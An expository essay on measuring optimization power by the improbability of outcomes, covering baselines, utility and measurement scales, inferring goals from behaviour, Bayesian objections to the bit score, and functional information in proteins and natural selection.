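# Measuring optimization power by its outcomes, and whether intelligence is a single quantity

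## The question and the ideas it rests on

In agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and the systems that pursue them, optimization means moving some part of the world towards outcomes that rank high on some ordering and would otherwise be rare. Natural selection, engineers and chess programs all optimize in this sense. On the broadest definitions, so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a crater. Researchers disagree about whether outcomes alone are enough to recognise an optimizing process and measure its strength. They also disagree about whether we could learn what intelligence is from such a measure, and whether intelligence is a single quantity.

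Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) starts with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms would be useless as a vehicle. Someone who drew a new arrangement at random every Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) would wait many times the age of the universe for even a wagon. The same holds on a smaller scale among cars that run. If the parts of a car's air conditioner were shuffled, nearly every result would be a car whose air conditioner does not work.

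But improbability alone does not distinguish the car from a heap of the same atoms. If every arrangement of the atoms has the same chance, any particular heap is as improbable as the Corolla. Thirty coin flips always give a sequence that had about one chance in a billion beforehand, and nobody infers from this that someone arranged the coins. The car differs from the heap because very few other arrangements would serve as well as the car, while countless others would serve as well as the heap. Claiming that something steered the result therefore requires a ranking of the possible results as well as their probabilities.

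The first question is whether an observer who sees only results can recognise optimization and measure it. The second is whether that measure, or any other, can place all intelligent things on one scale.

### Outcomes, orderings and baselines

The outcome space is the set of all results that could have occurred. For one throw of a die, it has six members. For the Corolla, it might contain every arrangement of its atoms or only every way of assembling the finished parts, and the analyst has to choose between these.

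A preference ordering ranks these outcomes from worse to better but does not specify by how much. The word "preference" suggests a mind, so the agent-foundations researcher Alex Altair uses the term "state ordering" instead. His *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) has two running examples, a space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries rock samples back to Earth. For the probe, lower positions rank higher, even if nobody wants it at the bottom. For the rocket, the ordering is nearly all-or-nothing. Having the samples safely on Earth ranks above every other outcome, and all the other outcomes tie. Samples waiting in an intact rocket rank no higher than samples destroyed in an explosion, because neither set is on Earth.

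The third ingredient is a baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold if no optimization took place. With all three in hand, one can ask how likely it was, under the baseline, that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would occur. Optimization power is the improbability of that event, usually in bits:

optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

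Yudkowsky proposed the formula. A bit is one halving of probability. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, no two of them tied, and the second best occurs. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, or one quarter, which is two halvings, or 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, and the worst scores 0 because an outcome at least that good was certain. Twenty bits correspond to a probability of about one in a million.

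Ties change the arithmetic a little. If we toss three fair coins and rank the results by the number of heads, three heads has probability 1/8 and scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because half of all results have two heads or more. One head scores about 0.19 bits. The third head therefore adds 2 bits, more than the first two together.

The number of bits depends as much on the baseline as on the result. If the coins were loaded to land heads nine times in ten, three heads would have a probability of 0.729 and count for less than half a bit. Altair works through the same problem for the rocket. An analyst who knew nothing could spread the probability evenly over all the space between the planet and Earth. One who knew how much fuel the rocket carried could restrict it to outcomes that release that much energy, and one who also knew the launch site could restrict it further, to orbits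 of that energy that pass through the site. Each piece of knowledge makes the safe return less surprising and lowers the count. In the crater example, an observer who has seen the terrain expects the probe to roll down. Only someone who could not see the surface through the fog would be surprised that probes dropped all over the planet end up in clusters.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that compares several proposed measures, allows the baseline to be one's beliefs about the outcome if one either does nothing or takes some default action. A reader's reply objects that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to build this into the baseline one must already know which tasks are hard where, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. The objection seems right, though limited, and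 a figure in bits means little without a stated baseline.

### Utility functions

An ordering doesn't show how large the gaps between outcomes are. The second best of three outcomes scores about 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Representing the gaps requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that gambles can be ranked by the expected value of those numbers.

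The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to find such numbers. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are relative to each other, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Suppose that point is a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

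The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, and the new numbers, u′ = 4u + 1, would rank every gamble exactly as the old ones did. In general, adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the preferences it represents. Bangkok has four times the utility of Amsterdam on the second scale, but the ratio is undefined on the first, where Amsterdam has 0, so "four times as good" does not describe the traveller's preferences. Ratios of differences, however, stay the same. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff on every scale that represents these preferences.

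This constrains any finer measure of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls a measure very questionable if rescaling the utilities changes it, since the rescaling alters nothing real. The count in bits is unaffected because it doesn't use utilities, but this also means it ignores the gaps between them.

### What different scales allow one to say

Orderings and utility functions are instances of a wider classification. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. (Stevens, a psychologist, also had a fourth type, in which numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts.)

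On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. A preference ordering is also ordinal. On an interval scale the differences are meaningful too, but the zero is a convention. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example, and utility is another. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, has a true zero, and it is the only one of the three on which it makes sense to call one thing twice another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. It is only about 10 per cent hotter on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero.

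Probabilities are on what Stevens later called an absolute scale, where even the unit is fixed. They give optimization power a natural zero, and its unit depends only on the choice of base 2 for the logarithm. A score of 40 bits is numerically twice a score of 20 bits, but that does not show that the process with the higher score had twice as much of some quantity in the world, such as effort or skill.

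The same caution applies to intelligence. Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess it on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. If that is right, one can rank people by their scores and perhaps compare the gaps between scores, but "twice as intelligent" has no meaning. He added that means and standard deviations computed from ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal, though he did not want to outlaw a practice that often led to fruitful results. Statisticians have disputed the classification since it appeared, though it remains a convenient way to describe what a number means. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to its use in the design of statistical software.

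### Total and partial orderings

All the scales above, except labels, require that any two things can be ranked or tied. Decision theorists call this completeness. They usually pair it with transitivity, which means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An ordering with both properties is called total, even if it has ties.

Transitivity and completeness can each fail. Yudkowsky gives a biological example against transitivity, in which one variant of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. He declines to call this cycle optimization, since the population makes no overall progress. Completeness is doubtful when the options differ in kind. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two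 more people living to sixty.

A partial ordering drops completeness, so it leaves two items incomparable when each is better in some respect. Suppose Ann scores 90 in chess and 50 in arithmetic, Ben scores 60 and 70, and Carla scores 95 and 75. Carla ranks above both because she beats them on each test. The scores alone don't rank Ann against Ben, since she is better at chess and he is better at arithmetic. This is different from a tie. If they were tied, one more point in chess would put Ann ahead, but here they would still be incomparable. Adding up the scores puts Ann ahead by 140 to 130, while counting arithmetic double puts Ben ahead by 200 to 190, so their ranking depends on how the tests are weighted.

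Measuring optimization in bits requires a total ordering, as Altair notes, because one has to know for every outcome whether the process gets credit for beating it. Two of the three score sheets are at least as good as Ann's (hers and Carla's), and two are at least as good as Ben's. If the three were equally likely outcomes, the formula would give Ann's and Ben's sheets 0.58 bits each, as though they had tied, even though nobody had said how to compare them.

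Philosophers call concepts like this multidimensional. As Hedden and Nebel (2024) explain in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, whether and how far such a concept, like democracy or biodiversity, applies depends on several underlying respects. These respects may be measured on different types of scale. Perhaps a person's pleasure has a true zero, while the contemplation of beauty can only be ranked as more or less. Anna Khmelnitskaya has proved that no rule for combining such mixed dimensions into one total ordering satisfies a certain set of plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem rests on too restrictive an idea of measurement, so they do not conclude that overall comparisons are impossible. They leave open which method of combining dimensions is right for which concept.

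### Optimization, agents and intelligence

Writers often use "optimizer", "agent" and "intelligence" almost interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Optimization is the weakest notion, since it requires only that a system's state move up an ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated introduction to the idea, stresses that a system can optimize without containing an optimizer, as a ball rolling downhill does. It adds that an ordering is enough to show that a state has improved, but comparing how strongly two processes optimize typically requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

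An agent choosing between actions under uncertainty needs more than an ordering of outcomes, as Altair explains in the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. In an example with five states, A, B, C, D and E, ranked from worst to best, one action leads to B with probability 30 per cent and to D with probability 70 per cent. Another leads to A with probability 40 per cent and to E with probability 60 per cent. The ordering alone doesn't determine which action is better. If the states have evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. If E's utility is slightly above 4, the second action is better, and if it is slightly below 4, the first is. On Altair's account, natural selection doesn't involve this kind of choice, because mutations simply occur and some of their carriers die.

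Two participants in that discussion questioned the boundary. One pointed to a published definition under which gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error used to train neural networks, might count as an agent. The other thought that having a utility function is trivial, because one can describe anything as maximizing something. Altair replied to the first that he was using the word "agent" differently, and allowed that someone might yet find a way to describe such processes as calculating expected utility. The line between optimization and agency therefore depends partly on definitions, but it is still worth drawing because a measure that requires only an ordering applies to far more things than one that requires utilities.

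Intelligence is the disputed term. Few people would call a crater intelligent for collecting probes, so intelligence must involve more than optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky reserved "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient and works across many domains.

### The main positions

On the outcome-based view, an improbably good result is evidence of optimization, and its degree of improbability measures the amount of optimization. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, instead asks whether a system moves predictably toward a small set of targets from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. A mechanism-based definition from the AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires the system to search internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Altair quotes this definition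 but sets it aside as too narrow. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a definition that only orders states, without measuring how good they are, is quite limiting.

Some researchers hold that a single number can define intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, for example, is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more. Others hold that intelligence has several dimensions and that nothing in the subject dictates how to weight them. Without a choice of weights, there is only a partial ordering, in which some agents can't be ranked against each other. A third position is that abilities could be distinct in principle and still rise and fall together closely enough for one number to be useful. This position is empirical and rests on the general factor, the one statistical dimension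 that best summarises people's positively correlated scores on different mental tests.

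## The view that optimization is known by its results

In *Belief in Intelligence*, one of several 2008 essays in which he set out the outcome-based view, Yudkowsky describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city getting a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but is confident that the car will reach the airport. The visitor would predict the same destination even if the friend lived on the other side of town and had to take a quite different route. Yudkowsky thinks it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict the steps.

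People usually predict what a system will do by describing its present state and working forward. To find out where the planets will be next year, an astronomer starts from where they are now and calculates their motion step by step. Some systems allow a shortcut. If a coin on a table shows heads and turns over once a minute, it will show heads again after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even. The same shortcut gives the coin's face at any minute in between, but it requires knowing which face the coin started on. The visitor can predict where the journey will end without knowing where it starts, but can't predict the route. To make this prediction, the visitor only has to believe that the friend wants to get them to the flight and knows the city well enough to plan a route.

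Yudkowsky finds the same pattern in chess. He plays too weakly to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster, so he would guess either player's next move by looking for the best one he could find, and his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore about how the game will end rather than about particular moves. He expects it to end in one of the many possible positions in which Kasparov has won. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on those positions, and a loss or a draw would be evidence against Kasparov's superiority.

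One reader objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without knowing how it will bounce. Another replied that someone who knew the odds of a left or right bounce at every bumper could work out from those odds alone that the ball would reach the bottom. But to predict that Kasparov will win, a weak player also has to know that he is trying to win. The odds the player gives each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough, because a machine that picked moves at random with those odds would probably lose.

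A thermostat set to 20 °C lets us predict the temperature of a room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. One reader used this example to argue that there is nothing strange about the airport drive, because all control systems work this way. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's position. He had already called "intelligence" too narrow a word for these situations and preferred "optimization process", which he also applied to natural selection, so a thermostat can be a weak optimizer without being a mind.

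### Counting the bits

Suppose the drive passes ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. The baseline is a driver who picks exits at random, so every route is equally likely. The ordering ranks arrival above everything else. Only the friend's route reaches the airport, so the baseline probability of doing at least as well is 1/59,049, and the score is −log₂(1/59,049), or about 15.8 bits. Each junction contributes about 1.58 bits, because the random driver has a one-third chance of picking the right exit.

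If nine routes led to the airport, a random driver would arrive once in 6,561 attempts, and arriving would score only 12.7 bits. A finer ordering also gives credit for near misses. Suppose again that one route is right, and that the two routes that go wrong only at the last junction end closer to the terminal than any other wrong route. A driver who took either of these would score 14.3 bits, because only three of the 59,049 routes (the right one and these two) end at least as close.

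Scores for independent tasks add up, so two such drives score 31.7 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found this odd. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states, one of which is the solution, scores 3 bits for solving it once and 6 bits for solving it twice, although the machine has not improved. The commenter proposed distinguishing the bits a machine exerts on a particular occasion from the bits one should expect it to exert per occasion. The distinction seems sensible, because the formula applies to a result, and a single result can be lucky or unlucky.

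The formula also leaves out effort. Another reader thought that climbing the only hill in a landscape takes less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty of a search depends on the method, since one method may get stuck where another succeeds at once. He wanted to measure the target's size independently of the method. He accounted for resources only in his proposed measure of intelligence, which divides optimization power by the resources used.

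### Surprise and disorder

Yudkowsky interprets the score as a measure of surprise. The 15.8 bits measure how surprising the car's arrival would be if nobody were steering it. He says that this "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", which means revising beliefs in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. A highly optimized result is therefore strong evidence that some process optimized it.

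He also connects the score with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When all 59,049 routes are equally likely, the uncertainty about the route is log₂ 59,049, or 15.8 bits. If only one route leads to the airport, learning that the car arrived removes all of it. If nine do, log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, remains, so learning that the car arrived removes 12.7 bits, the same as the score. When outcomes are equally likely, then, optimization power equals the uncertainty removed by learning that the result was at least as good as the one achieved.

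Yudkowsky uses an imaginary switch to show how optimization can be consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, which does not allow total entropy to fall. The switch determines whether the world survives. Nobody knows which way it is set, and an operation forces it into the safe position. That removes one bit of entropy from the switch, so at least one bit must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. People care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so disorder has decreased relative to their preferences. Someone whose preferences covered every detail of the universe, without any order, would have nowhere to put the waste and could not optimize anything. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, an essay from December 2025, lists dumping waste heat into the environment as the first of three ways for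 an agent to reduce the entropy of one part of the world without reducing the total.

A reader asked whether another mind might see only the photon and conclude that something was trying to emit photons and hit the switch by accident. The physics doesn't rule this out. The entropy account explains how optimization is physically possible but doesn't supply the ordering.

### Means and unknown ends

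Hardly anyone wants a Toyota Corolla for its own sake. People want it so they can get to the shops, and they want to get to the shops so they can eat. Yudkowsky still counts the car as optimized, because one can ask how useful it is for what its owners ultimately want and how few arrangements of its atoms would be as useful.

An observer who knows the planner's utility function and the probable consequences of each plan can measure plans in a similar way, by asking how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. If the planner understands the world better than the observer does, the observer may misjudge those consequences and underestimate the planner. *Optimization* suggests that the observer can notice this because the planner's results will be better, on average, than the observer expected from its plans.

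In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a harder case, in which the observer doesn't know the final goal. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a large machine of gleaming chrome, with dozens of perfectly meshing gears and flexible superconducting cables that carry heavy currents at high temperature. He has no idea what the machine is for, but he is sure that someone designed it. This looks like a counterexample to his own view, since he seems to recognise that something has hit a small target without knowing what the target is.

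His explanation is that the machine's parts solve problems that come up in the pursuit of many different goals. Gears are useful to anyone who needs to move mechanical force from one place to another, whatever the force is for. Most randomly shaped gears would jam or fly apart. Hard metal keeps its shape, which is useful to anyone who wants to do the same thing tomorrow as today. So the observer does have some targets in mind, but only intermediate ones.

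The argument has to assume, as Yudkowsky accepts, that the aliens' goals have some regularity. If they wanted something new and random at every moment, a durable machine would be no more use to them than a cloud, and dust on a desk would be as likely to be designed as an engine. An observer who expected no order in their goals could never detect optimization, but one who is open to finding it can conclude that the aliens like cheesecake after seeing cheesecakes made in many places and at many times.

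Some readers thought this came close to the watchmaker argument, which infers a divine designer from the complexity of living things. One of them pointed out that natural selection has also produced gears and electrical conductors. The alien machine is therefore better evidence for an optimization process than for a mind, and it doesn't show how that process worked internally. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, another essay from December 2025, discusses a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that is relevant to whether a system must model its environment to bring about a particular outcome.

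### Guarding against goals everywhere

After thirty coin flips, an observer could say that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. That puts the sequence at the top of the preference ordering, so the result scores 30 bits. In the discussion of *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the general worry that we can explain any behaviour as the optimization of something unless we restrict which preferences are plausible. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

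Yudkowsky's first safeguard is the principle of minimum message length, which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest message containing both the hypothesis and whatever it fails to predict. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should therefore shorten the description of what happens. But for the coin flips, specifying the desired sequence takes 30 bits, the same as writing down the flips, and adding the claim that a mind desired it makes the message longer.

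The result is different for repeated journeys. Suppose a drive could end at any of 1,000 places in the city, so naming one takes about 10 bits. Suppose also that it takes another 20 bits to say that the driver has a fixed destination and nearly always gets there. After one drive to the airport, the plain report takes 10 bits and the report with a goal takes 30. After three drives, they are about the same length. After ten, the plain report takes 100 bits and the report with a goal takes a little over 30.

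This is close to how Yudkowsky answered Hanson. Most things we usefully describe as optimizers have preferences that last from one observation to the next, and things of the same kind, such as people, often want similar things. John Wentworth later found a more exact connection between goals and short descriptions, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains. For any utility function, there is a probability distribution such that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing average message length in a code suited to that distribution.

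The second guard is for cases where the description does get shorter. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin always lands heads" compresses a long record of tosses just as well as "the coin wants to land heads", without mentioning wants. On Yudkowsky's view, one should speak of goals only when no simpler account describes the behaviour as well. He expects this to be the case when we can disturb a system in ways that make its steps unpredictable and still predict a narrow final outcome. If roadworks close a street on the way to the airport, a memorised list of turns becomes useless, but we can still predict that the friend will get there.

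A reader called Toby gave an example that shows why the second guard matters. One task is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Another is to output ten million bits that form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Only two strings solve the first task, all ones and all zeros, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings solve the second, so a song scores less, even though it is much harder to produce than the first output, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the song. But he conceded that, for a single problem, stating the goal may not be much shorter than stating the output. A very short program can produce a string of ten million ones, so the string gives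 almost no reason to speak of a goal, despite its enormous score.

Such cases may be common. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that extreme solutions to optimization problems are more likely to be simple under certain circumstances, and that coincidences among these solutions are more likely than a purely random model implies. If natural processes also tend to produce simple things, a baseline that treats every arrangement as equally likely will make some very good outcomes look more surprising than they are.

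A drawback of the second guard is that whether it is right to call something an optimizer depends partly on the observer's abilities, since one observer may find a simpler account where another can't. Yudkowsky says himself that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to humans, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. The score doesn't have this drawback, because once the baseline and the ordering are fixed, every observer will calculate the same 15.8 bits for the airport drive.

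### Why a high score is not yet evidence

The most serious objection came from a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, who compared Yudkowsky's inference to a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis is true. Optimization power is a p-value on a logarithmic scale, with "no optimization" as the null hypothesis and "at least as good" in place of "at least as extreme". A score of 10 bits corresponds to a p-value of 1/1,024. But to learn what a result shows about an optimizer, one needs the likelihood ratio instead of a tail probability. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that exact result is with an optimizer and without one.

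In the commenter's example, we know in advance that any optimizer in the situation would reach at least 100 bits, and the result scores 10. That score rules out an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts, which on its own would seem like good evidence for one.

The conclusion holds even without certainty. Suppose there are many finely graded outcomes, and an optimizer would land between 10 and 11 bits only once in a million cases. Under the baseline, the probability of landing there is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048. A result in that range is therefore almost 500 times more probable without the optimizer than with it.

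Statisticians know the general problem well. *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) stresses that p-values and the probabilities of hypotheses measure very different things. How much their values differ depends on the prior. They are often close, but not when the analyst assigns a large prior probability, often one half, to the null hypothesis being exactly true.

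Bringing in the alternative hypothesis does not fix the inference if one still uses tails after seeing the exact result. Benjamin and Berger proposed something like this for statistics in 2016. Their rejection ratio is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis if the alternative is true, divided by the probability that it does so if the null is true. Researchers can calculate it before they see any data, but *Frequentstein’s Bride* (2017) disputes its use as a measure of evidence. In the case of optimization, a score of exactly 10 bits rules out an optimizer that always reaches 100. Yet that optimizer is certain to reach at least 10, so the ratio for "at least 10 bits" favours it by 1,024 to 1. Someone who knew only that the score was at least 10 would be right to use that ratio, but someone who knows the exact score should use that instead.

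What Yudkowsky's inference needs is the ordinary form of Bayes' rule:

odds of an optimizer after seeing x = odds before × P(x | optimizer) / P(x | baseline)

The numerator of the likelihood ratio depends on assumptions about how strong an optimizer would be and what it would want. The commenter allowed that the original inference works if, given an optimizer, every number of bits is equally probable. Suppose an optimizer is equally likely to score in any of the hundred one-bit intervals from 0 to 100. The probability of a score between b and b + 1 bits is then 1/100 with an optimizer and 2^−(b+1) under the baseline, so the likelihood ratio is 2^(b+1)/100. A result between 10 and 11 bits favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1, while a result between 5 and 6 bits counts slightly against one, at 0.64 to 1. In this special case, each extra bit of score adds a bit of evidence, but the total is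 about 5.6 bits lower than the score because the optimizer's strength isn't known in advance.

Yudkowsky's essay already contains the idea behind this deduction. He writes that an observer uses up some of the evidence in supporting the hypothesis that an optimizer exists, some in inferring its target and some in inferring its power, so only the remainder is a gain. If he made a mistake, it was to suggest that the raw score could be used directly in the update.

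The number of bits needed to infer the target can be just as large, as the airport drive shows. Suppose each of the 59,049 routes ends in a different place, and we know that a driver with a destination is equally likely to have any of these places in mind and always gets there. A single drive that ends at the airport is then no evidence of purpose, since the probability of ending there is 1/59,049 whether or not the driver has a destination. If a second drive also ends at the airport, the likelihood ratio rises to 59,049 to 1, or 15.8 bits. The two drives score 31.7 bits, but the first half is used to find out where the driver wanted to go. A passenger who told the driver about the flight beforehand already knows the target and doesn't need those bits to infer it.

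The same reasoning applies to the alien machine. As one reader of *Recognizing Intelligence* put it, the observer must estimate how likely natural processes are to produce such a thing and how likely an intelligence is to produce it. Formal methods exist for inferring goals from behaviour, but a rough estimate may be enough for meshed gears, because they would be useful to builders with many different goals. Few builders would have a use for one particular scatter of dust, however improbable it is.

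## What living things and engineered products show about the process that made them

Nobody knows what fraction of possible machines would work as well as the one on Yudkowsky's alien planet, but biochemists can estimate the corresponding fraction for some molecules. Each unit of an RNA strand is one of four chemical letters, so a strand 100 units long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A laboratory can make trillions of random strands and find out how many do a particular job.

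In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed measuring the complexity of such molecules by how rare their performance is. Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, extended this measure, functional information, to any system whose parts allow many arrangements:

functional information = −log₂(fraction of all configurations that perform the function at least this well)

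This has the same form as Yudkowsky's formula, with the degree of function as the preference ordering. The baseline is usually a random choice among all configurations.

Suppose a ten-letter message must bring the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, as would MAINSTFIRE and various misspellings. Hazen and colleagues guess that about 1,000 of the 141 trillion ten-letter strings would get a quick response, which comes to about 37 bits (their paper gives 36). They also generated random programs in Avida, a simulation in which short computer programs copy themselves and mutate. Among programs of roughly a hundred instructions, about one in a thousand could do some logical or arithmetic operation, so that ability comes to about 10 bits.

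The number of bits depends on which function one names. A ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, may have many bits for that reaction and none for others. The function need not be useful to anyone. Hazen and colleagues suggest scoring ripples in sand by how much energy they dissipate from the wind or water flowing over them, and *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) proposes scoring dunes by their resistance to disturbance. A dune could score very high on such a measure even though wind is enough to explain it. A high score shows that randomly scattered sand would rarely do as well, but it doesn't show what kind of process arranged the sand.

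In principle, the measure also works for whole organisms. If there are Ω possible types of organism, and Q of them are at least as fit as a given cactus in its desert, its score is log₂(Ω/Q) bits. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) prove that this score is always within 4 bits of the average saving in message length from describing the cactus in a code that gives the fittest types the shortest names. Yudkowsky's idea that a goal should shorten the description of what happens therefore has a fairly exact counterpart in biology.

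### Random proteins that bind ATP

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, measured how often a protein made at random can do something a cell might need. They made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids in random order, and looked for those that bind ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for much of a cell's chemistry. Smith, Rosenow and colleagues (2007), in *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, explain that the length was chosen because many natural protein domains have between 50 and 100 amino acids, and ATP because every major class of enzyme includes proteins that bind it.

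A chemical bond joined each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so capturing a protein also captured the instructions for making more. Keefe and Szostak ran the mixture over a column carrying ATP, discarded whatever did not stick, copied the RNA of the rest and made a new batch of proteins from the copies. After eight rounds, 6.2 per cent of the proteins bound to the column. They belonged to four families, which appeared unrelated to each other or to any known natural protein.

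Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ works, which is 36.5 bits. Their experiment found only four families of working proteins among 6 × 10¹², which is one in 1.5 × 10¹², or about 40 bits. The estimate is therefore right only if the procedure lost about fourteen working proteins for each one it kept. Brem (2001) wrote in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that the early proteins seem to have used their attached RNA to help them hold the ATP, so 10¹¹ proteins without RNA might not include one that works. Brem also reports the estimate as covering any given biological activity, but the experiment tested only ATP binding.

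The number of bits also depends on the threshold for success. In a similar study of RNA molecules that bind GTP, a close relative of ATP, binding ten times as strongly took about 10 more bits. Estimates for different proteins are much further apart. Advocates of intelligent design often cite Douglas Axe's estimate of one working sequence in 10⁷⁷, or about 256 bits. *protein chimeras* (2020), a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, counters with gene-fusion experiments that found functional proteins at a rate of one in 330,000, or about 18 bits. But gene fusion builds new proteins by joining genes, so its baseline isn't a random string of amino acids. The two figures can't both be the rarity of functional proteins in general, and probably neither is.

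A library of 6 × 10¹² random proteins represents about 42 bits' worth of attempts, so it should contain some that score about 37 bits without a designer or a history of selection. The selection rounds only found these proteins. An observer who knew that a protein was the best of a random set, but not how large the set was, could not tell how surprising its score was.

### How selection accumulates bits

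Random sampling can't find functions much rarer than this, because each additional bit doubles the number of attempts needed. Finding a 100-bit function would take about 10³⁰ random proteins.

Selection avoids this difficulty when partial success brings some advantage. Suppose a function depends on 40 yes-or-no choices. If it works only when all 40 are right, finding it by chance takes about 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) attempts. But if each right choice helps on its own, selection can settle them one at a time. In a population where each pair has four offspring and two of them survive to breed, the survivors could be the half with the right choice. One generation would then settle one choice, and forty generations all of them.

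Worden (2022) argues in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* that if each pair has N offspring on average, the useful information expressed in a species grows in the long run by less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 2 bits for eight. Actual rates should be much lower, because survival rarely depends on one trait alone. In one of Worden's examples, half of a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and the blue-eyed animals survive 20 per cent better. If offspring inherit a parent's eye colour, the odds of blue eyes rise by a factor of 1.2 each generation and go from 1:1 to 99:1 in about 25 generations. The population gains about 0.9 bits over that time, or less than 0.04 bits per generation.

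In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura had already defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. He tied its growth to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. A population accumulates 1.44 times the load in bits per generation, according to the formula in his *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960). He put the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation, so selection would accumulate 37 bits in about 130 generations. Kimura estimated a total of about 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago, which at that rate implies an average of one generation every year and a half.

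In 1999 David MacKay calculated a far higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a population with a genome of G bits can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 bits if G is 10⁸. The model assumes that fitness is the sum of small contributions from separate parts of the genome. Worden calls this assumption absurd, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one of its enzymes fails, so the contributions multiply. His objection is only partly convincing, because in MacKay's model the fitter half of the offspring breed, and that half contains the same individuals whether each good gene adds a fixed amount to fitness or multiplies it by a fixed factor. The objection is stronger where a single wrong gene destroys fitness.

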